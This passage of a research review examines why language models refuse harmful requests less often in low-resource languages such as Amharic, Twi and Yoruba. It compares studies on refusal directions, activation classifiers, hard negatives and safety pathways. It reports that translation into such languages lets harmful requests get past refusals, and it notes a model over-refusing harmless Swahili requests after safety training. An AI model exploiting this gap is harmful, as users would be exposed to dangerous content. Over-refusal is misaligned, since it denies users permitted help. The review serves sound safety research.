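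In nearly all of Gemma's remaining failures, the classifier had missed the harm. In 67.8% of Qwen's, the classifier had flagged the harm, but the model still didn't refuse after the push. This was most extreme in Amharic, where the classifier flagged 83.6% of harmful requests, but Qwen still didn't refuse 52.1% of all harmful requests despite both the flag and the push. Some of these answers may not be compliance, because the judge had instructions to count a garbled or irrelevant answer as a non-refusal, and Qwen may simply write Amharic too badly to refuse in it.

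Studies that count harmful answers would record a garbled answer as safe. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* found that where rates of harm were lower, more answers were unusable and refusals did not increase.

Machine translation does not explain the whole pattern. Aziz and colleagues also used harmful requests that native speakers had written or edited in Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. The unmodified models refused 6% to 16% of these requests, while the classifier missed only about 5%.

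### Does weak separation explain the gap?

Aziz and colleagues were disputing an earlier paper. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* argued that models are easier to jailbreak in languages other than English because harmful and harmless requests form less distinct clusters in those languages. It measured this with the silhouette score, which compares each request's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the other one. A score of 1 means the clusters are perfectly distinct, and 0 means they overlap.

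The paper's figures fit this explanation badly. In Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 0.50 for English, 0.32 for Yoruba and 0.22 for German. Yet Llama complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German.

Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, found a much closer match in Qwen2.5 14B after adding three languages:

| Language | Harmful requests answered | Silhouette score |
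|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 |

These scores come from layer 30. The signal most like the English one appeared around layers 35 to 40 in Bashkir and 20 to 25 in Tajik, so measuring at layer 30 may miss much of it.

A low silhouette score is also compatible with a high AUC, because the silhouette score reflects every difference between requests, including topic and wording, while the AUC here uses only one direction. Two clusters can overlap heavily overall and still be easy to separate along that direction. Ivanova's results suggest that harm stands out less in the languages Qwen is weakest in, but not that it is absent from the model's representations.

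### Harmless requests that sound dangerous

A more serious objection is that the harmless requests in Aziz and colleagues' test were too easy to tell from the harmful ones. They were everyday instructions on unrelated subjects, so a model could separate the two sets by spotting a few alarming words. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (Balani and Panda, 2026) repeated the test with requests from *XSTest* (2023), a test suite that includes safe requests that sound dangerous, such as how to blow up a balloon.

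They trained a classifier on English activations and applied it to nine other languages. In the easy test, even the length of a request gave an AUC of 0.69. In the hard test, length was almost useless, at 0.53. These are some of the results for Qwen2.5 7B:

| Language | AUC, easy test | AUC, hard test |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
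| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

Aya Expanse showed nearly the same pattern, with 0.547 for Amharic in the hard test. So in Amharic both models could distinguish a plainly harmful request from an unrelated harmless one, but the English-trained classifier performed close to chance when the two requests sounded alike.

Translation errors could explain part of the drop. The hard test depends on small differences in wording, which a small translation model can easily lose, and Amharic had the worst translations by an automatic measure. But Vietnamese and Telugu scored about the same on that measure, and the AUC fell by 0.019 in Vietnamese compared with 0.208 in Telugu.

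Tokenization is harder to rule out. Qwen's tokenizer used about eight tokens in Telugu for each word of the English original, and about five in Amharic. Once Balani and Panda controlled for tokenization and translation quality, a language's resource level no longer had a statistically significant effect. Hindi needed about as many tokens as Amharic but lost far less, so tokenization is unlikely to be the full explanation either. Nine languages are too few to separate the causes.

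The classifier also wasn't trained on the target languages. Its failure in Amharic shows that the boundary it learned from English doesn't carry over, but a classifier trained on Amharic examples might still find a boundary in Amharic.

Even a classifier that separates harmful requests from harmless ones well may not have a usable threshold. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tested classifiers on pairs of harmful and harmless requests about the same topic, though it did not compare languages. The classifiers ranked the harmful request higher in 83% to 93% of pairs, but with thresholds set on broader data, they blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless requests. Aziz and colleagues' repair could have the same problem, because they chose its thresholds using easy harmless requests.

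### Less than a tenth of the English signal

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, reached a bleaker conclusion for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful English questions, then wrote a second version of each to suit local culture. The team calculated a direction r for each language, again by subtracting the average activations for harmless text from those for harmful requests. They then measured how much of the English direction each language retained:

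retained signal = r(English)·r(L) ÷ r(English)·r(English)

This is the gap between harmful and harmless text along the English direction, as a share of the same gap in English. For the corrected translations, the results were:

| Model | Twi | Hausa | Amharic | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 3.7% | −0.6% | 2.1% | −7.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.8% | −1.6% | −7.4% | 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.6% | 1.0% | −1.2% | −1.1% |

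Eleven of the 12 figures are below 10%, and six are negative. The culturally adapted versions gave similar results.

A small positive figure does not contradict Aziz and colleagues. Separation depends on the gap between harmful and harmless scores relative to their spread, not on the size of the gap in English. If the scores follow bell curves with the same spread σ, then

AUC = Φ(gap ÷ (σ × √2))

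where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. Suppose the gap is 10 in English and 1 in Twi, which is a retained signal of 10%. With a spread of 0.5 in Twi, the AUC is still 0.92. A faint signal can separate requests well and yet be too weak to trigger a refusal, which is close to what Aziz and colleagues propose.

The negative figures in Oppong and colleagues' table conflict with Balani and Panda's results. They mean harmful requests scored lower on average than harmless text, which would normally put the AUC below 0.5. The two studies share two models and two languages, and three of those four combinations have negative figures. Balani and Panda's easy test also gave Qwen an AUC of 0.98 in Amharic and 0.99 in Swahili, where Oppong and colleagues found about −1%.

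The choice of harmless text probably explains most of this. Aziz and colleagues translated the same harmless requests into every language, whereas Oppong and colleagues took theirs from unrelated datasets: safety prompts for English, general instruction data for Amharic, Hausa and Swahili, and parallel sentences for Twi. Subtracting the average for harmless text from the average for harmful text then captures differences in topic and format as well as harm, and these differences could point in any direction. The choice of layer matters less, at least for Qwen, since Oppong and colleagues used layer 16 and Aziz and colleagues used layer 15.

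The same problem affects another argument by Oppong and colleagues. They found that the directions for translated and culturally adapted requests were almost identical within each language, and suggest that the models understand the harm but that this information doesn't reach their safety mechanisms. But they calculated both directions by subtracting the same harmless text, which would make the directions similar even if the models understood neither version well.

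Their native speakers' notes are better evidence, and they suggest poor comprehension. When asked a question in Twi, Qwen replied in French that the question seemed to be in Wolof, a language of Senegal. AfriqueQwen, a model with extra pretraining on African languages, answered a harmful question in Twi with an invented Bible verse. One might expect this from a model whose Twi training text was mostly scripture, although one answer can't establish that. The paper's main example of a model that understands a harmful request and complies is Mistral answering in Swahili, but according to the note beside that example, Mistral failed to understand one version of the request and had limited understanding of the other.

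Oppong and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational. It gives good reason to doubt that these models understand Twi or Amharic well, but the retained-signal figures provide little evidence about whether harm can be detected from the activations.

### Can other languages use English safety pathways?

In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) studied how a signal of harm travels from layer to layer. They began with units that contribute to refusing harmful requests but matter less for ordinary ones. They then linked units in neighbouring layers that tended to be active together on harmful requests, or where changing one changed the other. They call these links safety pathways, and compared the English pathways with those for nine other languages, including Swahili, Bengali and Nepali.

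Answers tended to be safer in languages that shared more pathways with English. Disrupting these shared pathways raised the rate of unsafe answers far more than disrupting the same number of random ones, so the shared pathways seem to contribute to refusals.

The team then fine-tuned only the weights linked to the English pathways, less than 1% of each model, on harmful requests with safe answers in English and other languages. As a control, they tuned the same number of random pathways. These are the average rates of unsafe answers on MultiJail:

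| Model | Before | Random pathways tuned | Safety pathways tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.9% | 9.6% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.9% | 9.0% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 28.1% | 26.9% | 8.3% |

For Gemma and Qwen, the choice of pathways accounted for most of the gain. For Llama, tuning random pathways achieved most of the gain, so the safety examples probably mattered more than which pathways were tuned. The Qwen figures are somewhat uncertain because the paper gives the model's starting rate on MultiJail as 15.2%, 28.1% and 43.9% in different tables.

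The safety gains also extended to languages missing from the training examples. The team left out one language at a time and tested Gemma on it. Across five languages, the average share of unsafe answers fell from 10.1% to 3.9%. The share fell from 13.7% to 2.9% in Nepali and from 13.0% to 7.3% in Bengali. Gemma probably understood much of these languages from pretraining, since it could hardly have applied the safety training to them otherwise.

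Miao and colleagues conclude that harmful requests in other languages fail to reach the pathways that lead to refusal. Their results support this for languages the model knows fairly well. The results don't show why some languages share more pathways with English than others do. A language might share more simply because the pretraining data contains more text in it.

### What thin pretraining can still explain

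Aziz and colleagues' three models had learned enough of each of the six low-resource languages to recognise plainly harmful requests, which rules out the simplest pretraining explanation, at least for those models and languages. A modest adjustment also recovered many refusals. Miao and colleagues' results also suggest that the problem is best fixed in alignment training, as did the template experiments in the previous section.

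But a model needs much less knowledge of a language to spot a request full of alarming words than to tell a harmful request from a harmless one with similar wording. Balani and Panda's results suggest that models pretrained on little text in a language can do the first but not the second. This would also explain why Olmo, after safety training on harmful and harmless requests with nearly identical wording, refused almost half of the harmless ones in Swahili.

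Aziz and colleagues call the gap a failure of action rather than representation, but having little pretraining text in a language could also explain why its harmfulness scores are lower. None of these teams varied the pretraining text, so their results show where in the model the failure appears, not which stage of training caused it.
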